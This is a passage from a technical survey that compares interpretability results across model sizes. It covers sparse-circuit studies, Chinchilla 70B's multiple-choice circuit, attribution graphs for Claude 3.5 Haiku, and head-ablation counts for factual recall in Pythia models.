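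A replication suggests that the advantage in sparse language models is partly real. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) trained similar models on simple stories and counted the nodes in their circuits. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two templated tasks, matching a pronoun to a name and a simplified version of indirect object identification. On a third task, predicting whether ordinary sentences from the training text should end in a full stop or a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller. One task is weak evidence, but it hints that the advantage depends on how neat the task is.

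### Why wider models did better

For a model of a given size, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller and predictions worse. The capability-interpretability frontier is the curve of best available trade-offs between circuit size and prediction quality. Gao and colleagues widened the model without adding layers, and the whole curve improved. When they widened it while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, the model predicted text better and its circuits shrank.

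"Size" here means the total number of weights, including zeros. Widening a sparse model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed leaves each neuron with fewer connections. For example, if a matrix connects 1,000 channels to 4,000 neurons with 400,000 nonzero weights, each neuron has an average of 100 connections. Doubling the width to 2,000 channels and 8,000 neurons reduces that average to 50. In a dense model, the same change would increase each neuron's connections from 1,000 to 2,000. Gao and colleagues mention the falling number of connections, and they attribute the better predictions to the greater freedom training has in choosing which weights to keep.

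The post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by one of the paper's authors, explains that if most weights are zero and we treat neurons and channels as the features, most features can't be connected to each other. The wider models are in effect sparser, so we should expect the method to produce smaller circuits in them. We can learn little from these circuits about what happens when a company makes an ordinary model bigger.

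The paper describes three ways of making a sparse model more capable, and only one of them shrinks the circuits:

| Change to the model | Prediction of text | Circuits on the twenty tasks |
|---|---|---|
| More nonzero weights, same total | Better | Larger |
| More training text | Better | Generally larger |
| Greater width, same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |

The appendix result about training text is probably the most useful one for questions about capability in general. With the architecture and tasks unchanged, the circuits for these easy tasks tend to get bigger as the model gets better at predicting text.

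A different kind of sparse model separates the effects of width and sparsity more cleanly. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained 35 small models on children's stories, varying the width of the MLPs and the number of neurons that may be active at once. They had a language model describe what each neuron responds to, then scored how well the description predicted the neuron's behaviour on new text, with 0.5 as chance. Dense models scored 0.565 at the narrowest width and 0.667 at 32 times that width. Allowing only eight active neurons per layer at the greater width raised the score to 0.866. So extra width may help a little by itself, but sparsity helped about twice as much. These models limit activations rather than weights, so they are only loosely comparable to Gao and colleagues' models.

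### A moving axis and a fixed one

The frontier plots pretraining loss, which measures capability, against circuit size, which measures interpretability. Pretraining loss covers all the training text, so it falls whenever a model learns to predict anything new. Circuit size is measured on the same twenty tasks for every model, so it doesn't reflect behaviour a better model has learned outside those tasks.

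This is a fixed-task comparison, so it measures the effect of model size on a shared set of tasks. At equal pretraining loss, the wider sparse model handles quotes, brackets and loops with fewer edges, which suggests that its simple behaviours are less tangled. But a wider model with a lower loss than a narrower one must predict some tokens better, and nobody measured the circuits behind those predictions. Those circuits could be just as small or have thousands of edges, and the frontier would look the same.

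The paper also uses the twenty tasks for a measurement that doesn't count edges. A node is easier to explain if only its being on or off matters, so Gao and colleagues replaced the activations in each circuit with two-valued versions and checked how much performance remained. The results were noisy, but nodes were generally easier to treat as on or off in wider models with the same number of nonzero weights, which agrees with the circuit-size results. Adding nonzero weights also helped, though it made circuits larger, so the choice of measure matters even when the tasks are fixed.

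### What a fixed target loss equalises

A target loss of 0.15 is an absolute standard, the same for every task and model, unlike the 80% faithfulness that Tigges and colleagues required. This is useful for comparing models of different sizes, because a strong model doesn't need a bigger circuit just to reproduce its extra accuracy.

A fixed target loss can also bias the comparison in favor of the large model. Suppose the full small model has a loss of 0.12 on a task and the full large model has 0.01. The small model can lose very little performance before its loss reaches 0.15, while the large one can discard many useful parts. The large model's circuit could then be smaller only because the full model started with a lower loss. Comparing models at equal pretraining loss reduces this problem. Comparing models of different widths with the same number of nonzero weights is more exposed to it,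 because widening improves the loss. Equal loss doesn't make the tasks equally difficult either, as the quote and bracket circuits show.

A fixed target also rewards a circuit for right answers, even if the full model reaches them differently. Drori tested this with prompts like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the model should continue with "him". The training prompts always paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could use the first name, or use the second and choose the opposite pronoun. The full model gets 81% right when both names have the same gender, so it must be using the first name. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached a loss below 0.15. Many of the resulting circuits used only the second name and failed almost completely when the genders matched.

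Drori also invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task at a similar loss. A small circuit that meets the target is therefore weak evidence that the model has the ability. This makes the competence gate less reliable if researchers apply it to the circuit instead of the full model.

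These failures may be worse in the replication than in the original. Drori replaced pruned activations with zero, which gives smaller circuits. He later suggested that replacing them with averages, as Gao and colleagues did, might have been more faithful, though it would take about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method falls short of the strictest tests of faithfulness.

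Zhang equalises circuits in a better way, by matching how well each one reproduces its own model's decisions, including its mistakes. For each image class, Zhang found the circuit that agreed least with its model and trimmed every other model's circuit to the same level of agreement. This gives no credit to circuits that correct their model's mistakes, and no advantage to a model for accuracy alone.

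### Harder tasks

Gao and colleagues say that keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters remains a challenge, and Barez and colleagues still describe it as one in 2026. Gao and colleagues found that circuits for their more complex tasks contain more nodes that are also used for other things. For complex behaviours in more capable models, they expect extremely large and complicated circuits even on optimistic assumptions, and they think some behaviour may have no simple description. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), written for a general audience, describes the circuit for variable tracking, one of the twenty easy tasks, as only partly explained.

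Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked under the paper's announcement how the method would scale to something like a model's high-level goals, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues suggest one route in the paper, which is to train a sparse model to mirror a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusal. Their preliminary experiments with mirrored models used two of the twenty Python tasks.

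The follow-ups from 2026 haven't filled the gap. Drori's tasks were about as easy as the originals. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, avoided the compute needed for sparse training by approximating a weight matrix from an existing dense model as the product of two sparse ones. This let them work on models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, though only one matrix at a time in the Qwen models. Their tasks were again simple: greater-than, indirect object identification, gendered pronouns and completing Python documentation. They compared methods of finding circuits within each model, so their results don't show how circuits change with model size.

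In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without using tasks. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe the kind of text on which the weight mattered, and checked the description on new text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from one of Gao and colleagues' sparse models had a reliable description, compared with 1.5% in Drori's dense model and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. The models differ in training data as well as sparsity, so the 15% figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, but Drori's own sparse model, trained on the same stories as the dense one, scored 9.6%. Sparse training clearly helps, but about 85% of the sampled weights in Gao and colleagues' model still lacked a reliable short description, even though the circuit for closing quotes in this type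 of model is small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

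## Multiple-choice answering in Chinchilla 70B

Lieberum and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, chose a task because small networks failed it, whereas Tigges and colleagues and Gao and colleagues used tasks that small networks can do. They wanted to know whether methods developed on networks like the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 Small would still work on a model about 600 times larger. They studied how Chinchilla 70B, the largest of the three sizes they tested, answers questions from MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from high-school biology to professional accounting.

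### A task that only the largest model could do

Each prompt gives a question and four options labelled A to D, and ends where the model should produce a letter. The model has to work out which option is right and then find its letter. Guessing would score 25%. Lieberum and colleagues scored each model in two ways, by the letter and by the text of the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
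|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla 1B | 25% | 27% |
| Chinchilla 7B | 26% | 32% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model does seven points better than chance when scored on the answer's text, but no better than chance when scored on its letter. Lieberum and colleagues take this to mean that it has some of the knowledge but can't match an answer to its letter. A seven-point margin is weak evidence for that, so they also ran a test that needs no knowledge. It gives a random word fragment such as "concent" and asks which of four options is the same fragment. Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had a loss of about 1.39 (ln 4), which is the loss from giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%. This suggests they limited their answers to the four letters but couldn't identify the correct one.

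So the ability that only the 70B model had was quite narrow. Lieberum and colleagues analysed how the model gets from the right answer to the right letter, and left how it determines which answer is right to future work.

### Finding the last stage of the circuit

Because the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can calculate how much each head and MLP contributes directly to the logits of the four letters. Lieberum and colleagues subtract the average over the letters:

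$$d = \frac{1}{r}\left(w_{\text{correct}} - \frac{w_A + w_B + w_C + w_D}{4}\right)\cdot f$$

Here $f$ is the component's output at the last token, $w_A$ to $w_D$ are the vectors that turn the residual stream into the logits of the letters, and $r$ is the model's final scaling factor. A component that adds 2.0 to the right letter and 0.4 to each of the others has a direct effect of 1.2. One that adds 2.0 to all four has a direct effect of zero, so the measure excludes components that only make the model more likely to answer with a letter. One run of the model per prompt gives the direct effect of every component, so the method takes little compute even at 70 billion parameters.

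Averaged over 128 prompts, a few components had fairly large effects and many others had small ones. The top 45 (32 heads and 13 MLPs) account for 80% of the summed positive effect. That sum excludes components that work against the right answer, and 80% of it is not the same as 80% faithfulness.

Lieberum and colleagues then checked the 45 components by activation patching. They took two questions with different right answers, copied a component's output from the second question's run into the first's, and measured how far the model moved towards the second question's answer. This total effect matched the direct effect only loosely. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and they have no satisfying explanation for this. But patching all 45 components together recovered most of the model's accuracy and loss on the questions they used.

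The joint test provides good evidence about the last stage of the circuit but little about earlier stages. The copied outputs come from a complete run on the second question, so they already contain the results of everything the earlier layers did. Lieberum and colleagues acknowledge that patching in this direction finds a cross-section of the circuit and that most of the rest is undiscovered.

### How the heads find the right letter

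The paper sorts the heads into four rough groups by where they attend. "Correct letter" heads attend from the last token to the letter of the right answer and raise its logit. A second group attends about equally to all four letters, and a third mostly to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is. The fourth group, late in the network, seems to amplify information already present. Most of the MLPs also specialise in one or two letters, and some of them worsen results for the other letters. A good score can therefore come from a mixture of parts that follow a general rule and parts that don't.

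The correct letter heads seem to be central to the general rule. A preliminary analysis suggests that they rely on earlier heads, called content gatherers, which attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the last token. A correct letter head uses that information as its query, compares it with a key at each of the four letters, and attends to the best match.

To study this comparison, Lieberum and colleagues subtracted the average query and the average key, then used singular value decomposition to find the few directions along which the remainders vary most. Each head has 128 dimensions, but three directions captured about 65–80% of the variation, and restricting the heads to those three did not noticeably change their effect. In this space, the keys for A, B, C and D sit at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the queries point towards the corner for the right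 answer. Four points with their average subtracted span at most three dimensions, so we should expect three if the head only tells four options apart. The result shows that the comparison is simple, but it doesn't show what the head is comparing.

Their guess was that the three directions encode "Nth item in a list". If so, the explanation should survive changes to the labels and layout:

| Change to the prompt | Result |
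|---|---|
| Different separators between options, or no introductory sentence | No significant difference |
| Random capital letters such as O, E, B and P | The three directions recover only a third to a half of the loss |
| The numbers 1 to 4 | The model itself does the task poorly, and the correct letter heads don't seem to contribute |

With random letters, the queries and keys pointed in roughly the same directions as before but were weaker. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use partly a general feature for position in a list and partly something specific to the letters A to D. They described the heads' behaviour in a few lines of pseudocode, but warned that its variable names are only correct to a first approximation. For example, the pseudocode isn't enough to predict what the model does with options labelled 1, 2, C and D.

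### What the case supports

The study is good evidence that existing tools can find the parts of a 70-billion-parameter model that matter for the last step of a task, and that there may be few of them. The 32 heads are about 0.6% of the model's 5,120. The analysis took a lot of manual work, and Lieberum and colleagues call their results relatively noisy and at times contradictory.

The Chinchilla study provides no evidence about a trend with size, because the smaller Chinchilla models can't do the task. Its 45 components are also not directly comparable to the 14 heads that Tigges and colleagues found for indirect object identification in Pythia-160M. The two studies used different tasks and different rules for including a component, and the 45 components are only the end of a circuit, while the 14 heads are a whole one.

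Lieberum and colleagues chose a task that the smaller models couldn't do, which should make the study harder. But they used only six MMLU topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well, because they assumed this would make the circuit easier to find. They then concentrated on the final components, leaving out the part of the computation that probably varies most between easy and hard questions. Testing only what the model can do doesn't require such a narrow choice, since a researcher could take questions from any topic and keep the ones the model gets right. Comparing those with questions from the six best topics would have measured the effect of question choice within the 70B model, without needing a smaller one.

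The researchers found largely the same components on the synthetic questions, so the last stage isn't specific to the six topics. But these questions are even easier than MMLU, so they can't show whether the circuit changes when the model is less sure of the answer.

### The same ability in much smaller models

Later models can do the task at a small fraction of Chinchilla 70B's size. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 models on MMLU by letter and by text. These are four of their results, with five worked examples in the prompt, as in the Chinchilla test:

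| Model | Accuracy by letter | Accuracy by answer text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33% | 37% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58% | 42% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 47% |

The prompts differ from DeepMind's, so small gaps between the two tables mean little. Still, an 8-billion-parameter model roughly matches Chinchilla 70B when answering by letter, and a 3-billion-parameter model scores far above chance. The 1B model gets 42% by letter with no worked examples but only 33% with five, so whether it counts as able to do the task depends partly on the prompt.

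MMLU tests both knowledge and the ability to match answers to letters, so tests that isolate the matching are more informative. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses questions that contain their own answer, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colours. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses an expanded version of this task. Qwen-2.5 0.5B and Gemma-2 2B got every question right, and Llama-3.1 8B got 92%. GPT-2 Small got 6%. It could score below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options because it was free to produce any token. Qwen-2.5 0.5B therefore got a perfect score on a test much like the one that Chinchilla 7B failed.

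Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) designed the *OLMES* evaluation standard partly because smaller base models (models without further training to follow instructions) still needed scoring by answer text, while larger ones could use letters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this standard and, on most multiple-choice tests, uses the better of each model's two scores. The claim that only large models can answer by letter was true of the three Chinchilla models, but it isn't a fixed property of multiple-choice questions, so a study that relies on it should name the model family, the year and the prompt.

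### Why the ability appeared late

A model with 0.5 billion parameters can do the task, which supports Lieberum and colleagues' view, given in a footnote, that it isn't inherently hard. They also suggest that the ability came late because such questions are rare in training data, but this is still a guess. Newer models differ from Chinchilla in many ways besides how many multiple-choice questions were in their training data, and none of these studies counted those questions for any model.

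The best evidence comes from a model of fixed size. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested saved versions of the base model Olmo 7B from different points in training. Its accuracy on the colour questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between steps 80,000 and 100,000, out of about 652,000. Someone who tested it at step 80,000 would have concluded that a 7B model can't do the task. This fits the idea that models need enough exposure, though it doesn't show that exposure to multiple-choice questions in particular caused the improvement. The experiments that planted tasks of known frequency in OLMo models address why only larger models might learn rare tasks.

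If the footnote is right, the task is much less useful as a test of scale, because matching an answer to a letter is a simple lookup that Chinchilla 7B hadn't learned. Explaining it in a 70B model is then closer to explaining an easy task in a large model, which a fixed-task comparison already does, than to explaining something that takes 70 billion parameters.

Chinchilla does poorly when the options have numbers, so it may have learned the task only partly. The messy result for random letters, where features resisted a clean description even though the task was easy, may therefore not be evidence to the contrary. Chinchilla would then resemble GPT-2 Medium, which was near the limit of its ability on the colour task of Merullo and colleagues and used a mechanism that often failed.

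### Circuits in the smaller models

Wiegreffe and colleagues looked for the mechanism in Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using the colour questions, MMLU, and a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage. In all three models, a few middle layers determine the answer at the last token, and a small number of heads then raise the score of the correct letter. In Olmo, they used patching to trace the first step mainly to one head in layer 24 of 32. The MLPs raised the scores of all four letters about equally, unlike the specialised MLPs in Chinchilla.

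The important layers were largely the same across datasets, even though accuracy differed a lot. This suggests that Lieberum and colleagues lost little by studying only their six best topics, at least for the last stage. But the evidence covers only questions that the models answered correctly, and whatever makes a question hard may happen in earlier layers.

The experiments with unusual letters may help explain the mixed result in Chinchilla. When the options were labelled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo and Qwen first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and switched to the right symbols only in later layers. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that in Olmo, layer 24 may encode the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If Chinchilla has a similar late step, the correct letter heads would be only part of how it handles unfamiliar labels.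 Nobody has checked this in Chinchilla, which isn't publicly available.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B also seem to choose an option first and look up its letter afterwards, as in the circuit that Lieberum and colleagues sketched. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal state, and then shuffled the letters without moving the options. Just after the last option, the probes could still identify the position of the winning option but not its new letter. Near the point where the model answers, this reversed.

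Mueller and colleagues also scored how well automatic methods find circuits, which gives some comparison across sizes. They kept between 0.1% and 100% of a model's connections and measured faithfulness at each step. The score is the area between the faithfulness curve and perfect faithfulness, so 0 is best, and random circuits score about 0.7. These are the scores for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, the method Tigges and colleagues used:

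| Task | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Colour questions | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| Easier science questions | not scored | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Harder science questions | not scored | not scored | 0.22 |

On the colour questions, the largest model has the worst score, but this is hardly a trend, because the three models come from different families and a simpler version of the method gives 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09. The Llama column is more informative because it holds the model fixed while the questions get harder. The score for the harder science questions is twice that for the easier ones (with the simpler method, 0.18 against 0.11). The circuits for harder questions therefore seem to be less compact, or at least harder for these methods to find. Fewer of the smaller models have scores as the questions get harder.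 The cells without scores belong to models that got 73% or less of those science questions right, while the models with scores got at least 79%.

The comparison that Lieberum and colleagues couldn't make is now possible, since several model families have small members that answer multiple-choice questions well enough. Wiegreffe and colleagues and Mueller and colleagues analysed one size per family, so neither study isolates the effect of size. A study that does will have to compare the same stage of the circuit in each model. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (2026) describes "decision heads" that, like Chinchilla's correct letter heads, act at the last token of a multiple-choice prompt. But they attend mainly to the text of the options, so they are closer to Chinchilla's content gatherers. Counting both decision heads and correct letter heads as "the heads that choose the answer" would make two models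 look more alike than they are.

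## Prompts chosen by hand in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Most of the studies so far chose their tasks before anyone knew whether the circuits would be understandable. Gao and colleagues explained only three simple-looking circuits by hand, but they measured all twenty. Researchers at Anthropic took a different approach in two papers published together in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described a tool that draws a diagram of how a model arrived at a particular output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic had released in October 2024, and published cases in which they had learned something from the tool. Whether a prompt appeared in the paper therefore depended partly on whether the researchers could use the tool to explain the model's output.

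### Building an attribution graph

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to predict the outputs of the model's MLPs. Its units, called features, are mostly inactive on any given token, and many respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives a "replacement model".

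The replacement is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues also studied 18L, a small 18-layer research model, and its best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. So for each prompt they want to explain, they add "error nodes" that correct whatever the features got wrong, and they keep the original model's attention patterns on that prompt. The corrected version gives exactly the original output, but nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the method can't explain why the attention heads attended where they did.

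An attribution graph is a map of this corrected model on one prompt. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the possible outputs. The edge from a feature $s$ to a feature $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active $s$ is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the strength of the connection on this prompt. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can say how much of the push towards "Austin" came from the "Texas" features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour, but what remains often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then group related features by hand and draw a much simpler diagram.

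The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original and check whether the other groups and the output change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues tried to run these tests only after choosing their cases, so their selection favoured prompts with readable graphs, but probably not prompts on which the tests worked.

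### Which examples a smaller model can do

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". This intermediate step suggests that Haiku does not only recall a memorised answer, though the graph also has a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

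This example doesn't need a model as capable as Haiku. In an August 2025 post on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues showed a graph for Gemma-2 2B, which they call a relatively weak model. The graph has the same Texas step and the same kind of shortcut as Haiku's.

The other example is the sum "calc: 36+59=". One path in Haiku estimates the rough size of the answer, about 92, while another works out the last digit, using features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. Suppressing the "ends in 6" features made Haiku answer 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into such results.

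18L can add too, getting 98.6% of two-digit sums right against 100% for Haiku, but it does much worse without the prefix "calc:", which Haiku doesn't need. The addition study therefore makes a small comparison on a fixed task, with the prompt adjusted to suit the smaller model. Ameisen and colleagues found similar families of features in both models, but those in 18L were less precise, which may be why it makes mistakes. They based their main diagram on Haiku because its patterns were clearer. Haiku was, if anything, easier to explain on this task, though its replacement model also had three times as many features as 18L's.

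Among the well-known examples, planning a rhyme comes closest to being a task that only large models can do. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active at the line break, before the second line begins, and suppressing "rabbit" makes the model write a line that ends in "habit". *Where's the Plan?* (2026) tested whether probes could predict the rhyming word better from the line break than from the next position. The difference was clear only in the largest Qwen3 model and the largest Llama-3 model, and not in the models of up to 8 billion parameters in either family.

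A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so this doesn't show that the largest models plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for causal evidence of planning in Qwen-3 models. The larger ones completed more than half of the couplets with a correct rhyme, but even they seldom built the line around a word chosen in advance. Since a model can rhyme without planning the rhyme, two models might both pass a competence gate for rhyming while only one of them has the planning mechanism found in Haiku.

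### About a quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this difficult to quantify precisely. They describe the published examples as success cases and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and offer them as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Selection does no harm to that kind of claim, because one well-tested poem is enough to show that Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme.

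Selecting prompts does much more harm when comparing small and large models. Suppose a tool explains 25% of prompts in a small model and 5% in a large one. A team that wants ten good examples from each would need to try about 40 prompts on the small model and 200 on the large one. If it publishes only the ten successes from each, the two models will look equally interpretable, although the tool works five times less often on the large one. Selection would also hide the difference if the tool worked better on the large model, and it can make a model of any size look interpretable as long as the tool occasionally succeeds.

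A competence gate also selects prompts, but by what the model can do. Choosing prompts by whether the tool explained them biases the comparison, because the tool's success is what the comparison is meant to measure. The remedy is to fix a list of prompts in advance and report how often the tool succeeds on it at each model size.

The figure of a quarter is a share of whatever prompts the researchers thought of trying, so it isn't a rate of this kind. It may be too high if they avoided prompts that looked hopeless, or too low if they preferred unusually interesting ones. Neither paper gives a matching figure for 18L. "Satisfying" is also a personal judgement, with no threshold like the 80% faithfulness that Tigges and colleagues required. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much behaviour their simplified diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out parts that are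 necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a maths problem".

The tool's failures don't closely follow task difficulty either. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the tool traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. The answer comes from induction heads, which researchers have understood for years in models with two layers. In multiple-choice questions, the tool also misses the main step, where the model identifies the right option, because that step depends on attention. In a request for malware with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes. The tool can therefore miss a mechanism found in tiny models even though it can trace planning in a much larger one.

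Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they can't tell whether Haiku wasn't planning or the transcoder had no feature for the planned word. A success rate would count both cases as failures, although only the second is a failure of the tool.

### Figures for both models

Ameisen and colleagues report several measurements for both 18L and Haiku:

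| Measure | 18L | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on two-digit addition | 98.6% | 100% |
| Features in the largest transcoder | 10 million | 30 million |
| Tokens used to train that transcoder | About 3 billion | About 16 billion |
| Reconstruction error | About 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Average number of active features per token | 88 | 235 |

Reconstruction error, the gap between the transcoder's predictions and the real MLP outputs, is almost twice as large for Haiku, even though Haiku's transcoder has three times as many features and uses more of them on each token. By this measure the larger model looks harder to explain, but the addition features suggest the opposite.

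This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It covers only two models, and Haiku's transcoder may be too small for the number of concepts Haiku has. 18L has had only its initial training, while Haiku's transcoder also had to cover text from Haiku's later fine-tuning. Ameisen and colleagues also adjusted the sparsity penalty differently for the two models. Giving models of different sizes equally good transcoders would take a lot of compute. They estimate that a transcoder with 2 million features for Gemma 2 2B would take about 210 hours on an H100 chip, and one with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B about 3,844 hours.

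The researchers also built something close to a preset list, a set of 260 short passages from ordinary text for scoring graphs automatically. The passages are much duller than the showcased prompts. In one, the model has to continue "Good" with "luck", and in another, from a patent, it has to produce "coupled". One score, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that runs back to the prompt through features rather than error nodes. It measures how much of the computation the tool captures, but a graph can score well and still be too tangled to follow.

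When Ameisen and colleagues tested how often the replacement model matches the original, they kept only tokens that the original model predicts correctly with less than 80% confidence. If a researcher comparing a small and a large model applied this rule to each separately, the larger model would get harder passages, because its confidence would exceed 80% on many tokens where the smaller model's would not. The comparison would then be capability-matched, even though the text came from the same source.

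Lindsey and colleagues make one comparison between model sizes on texts they didn't select by whether the tool worked. They took paragraphs on varied topics, with French and Chinese translations, and divided the number of features active in both versions of a text by the number active in either. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between English and Chinese. A model that reuses its features across languages may need fewer separate explanations, but overlap alone doesn't show that anyone understands the features.

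### Graphs for open models of several sizes

Anthropic publicly released its tools for making these graphs, with examples from Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.2 1B, and by August 2025 people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. Users choose their own prompts, so these graphs don't provide a success rate. The joint post reported that the behaviours and mechanisms found in small models were often less "exciting" than those in Haiku, and that error nodes often block the important circuits.

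Hanna and Ameisen come closest to the comparison the Haiku papers lack. They studied five Qwen-3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on tasks they had fixed in advance. In the main task, the model reads "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to produce "an", which is right only if "accountant" follows. They computed a graph for every example and used a rule to identify planning features, which had to be active on the last token and either promote the planned word or activate mostly on texts containing it. This is a good way to keep the results from depending on which graphs are easy to read.

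Only the 14B model reliably chose "an". The 0.6B and 1.7B models always chose "a", and the 4B and 8B models were in between. When the 4B and 8B models failed, they had far fewer active planning features than when they succeeded, but making those features five times as active greatly improved their answers. So a model that fails a competence gate can still have part of the mechanism, and a study that drops every failed item would miss this.

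Even this study doesn't show whether the graphs became easier or harder to understand with size, because Hanna and Ameisen read only some of them by hand. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports a replacement score of about 0.8 for both GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B, but one rounded figure for two small models can't show a trend either. There doesn't seem to be a published study that reports, for models of several sizes, what share of a preset list of prompts people could explain.

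One reason is probably the labour of reading the graphs. Ameisen and Lindsey's teams say that when the method works, a trained person usually understands the overall picture of a graph within one to two hours. At that rate, reading 260 graphs would take 260 to 520 hours for each model. Automation may reduce this. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) groups features without manual labelling and evaluates the results on 82 entities in four domains, although facts about entities are among the easier cases for these graphs.

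A much shorter list of prompts would save time but might not show whether the models differ. If people could explain 25 of 100 prompts in a small model and 15 of 100 in a large one, the 95% margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about eleven points, so the data would be compatible with no difference. With 260 prompts for each model, the margin would fall to about seven points.

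## Factual recall on shared facts and on each model's own facts

Venkatesh ran a fixed-task comparison and a capability-matched one on the same models. For the Pythia models, the two gave conflicting results on whether the largest model is easier or harder to explain. The paper is a single-author preprint from May 2026, later accepted at ICML's Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop. The workshop is non-archival and welcomes work at any stage (*Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, 2026), so acceptance is weak evidence that anyone checked the numbers closely.

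### The facts and the count

Venkatesh studied three Pythia models, with 160 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, and three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion. All six got the same 493 prompts from ten domains, including geography, chemistry, sport and mythology. Each prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "The currency of Japan is the". The model only has to produce the first token of the answer, so "George" is correct for "The author of 1984 is".

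Of Pythia's 493 facts, 84 are in the shared set because all three models recall them. The intact model answers every fact in both sets correctly, so losing 80% of its accuracy means getting four in five answers wrong. The count is the number of heads, ablated in order of importance, needed to cause that loss. Venkatesh takes a low count to mean that recall is concentrated in a few heads, which should make it easier to study.

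These are the counts for Pythia, with each count's share of the model's heads in brackets:

| Model | Heads in the model | Heads to ablate, own facts | Heads to ablate, 84 shared facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 (94%) | 135 (94%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 36 (9%) | 50 (13%) |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 4 (0.4%) | 93 (9%) |

The smallest model probably has the same count in both columns because its two sets of facts are nearly the same. The shared set includes only facts that the weakest model recalls, and the larger models are likely to recall most of those.

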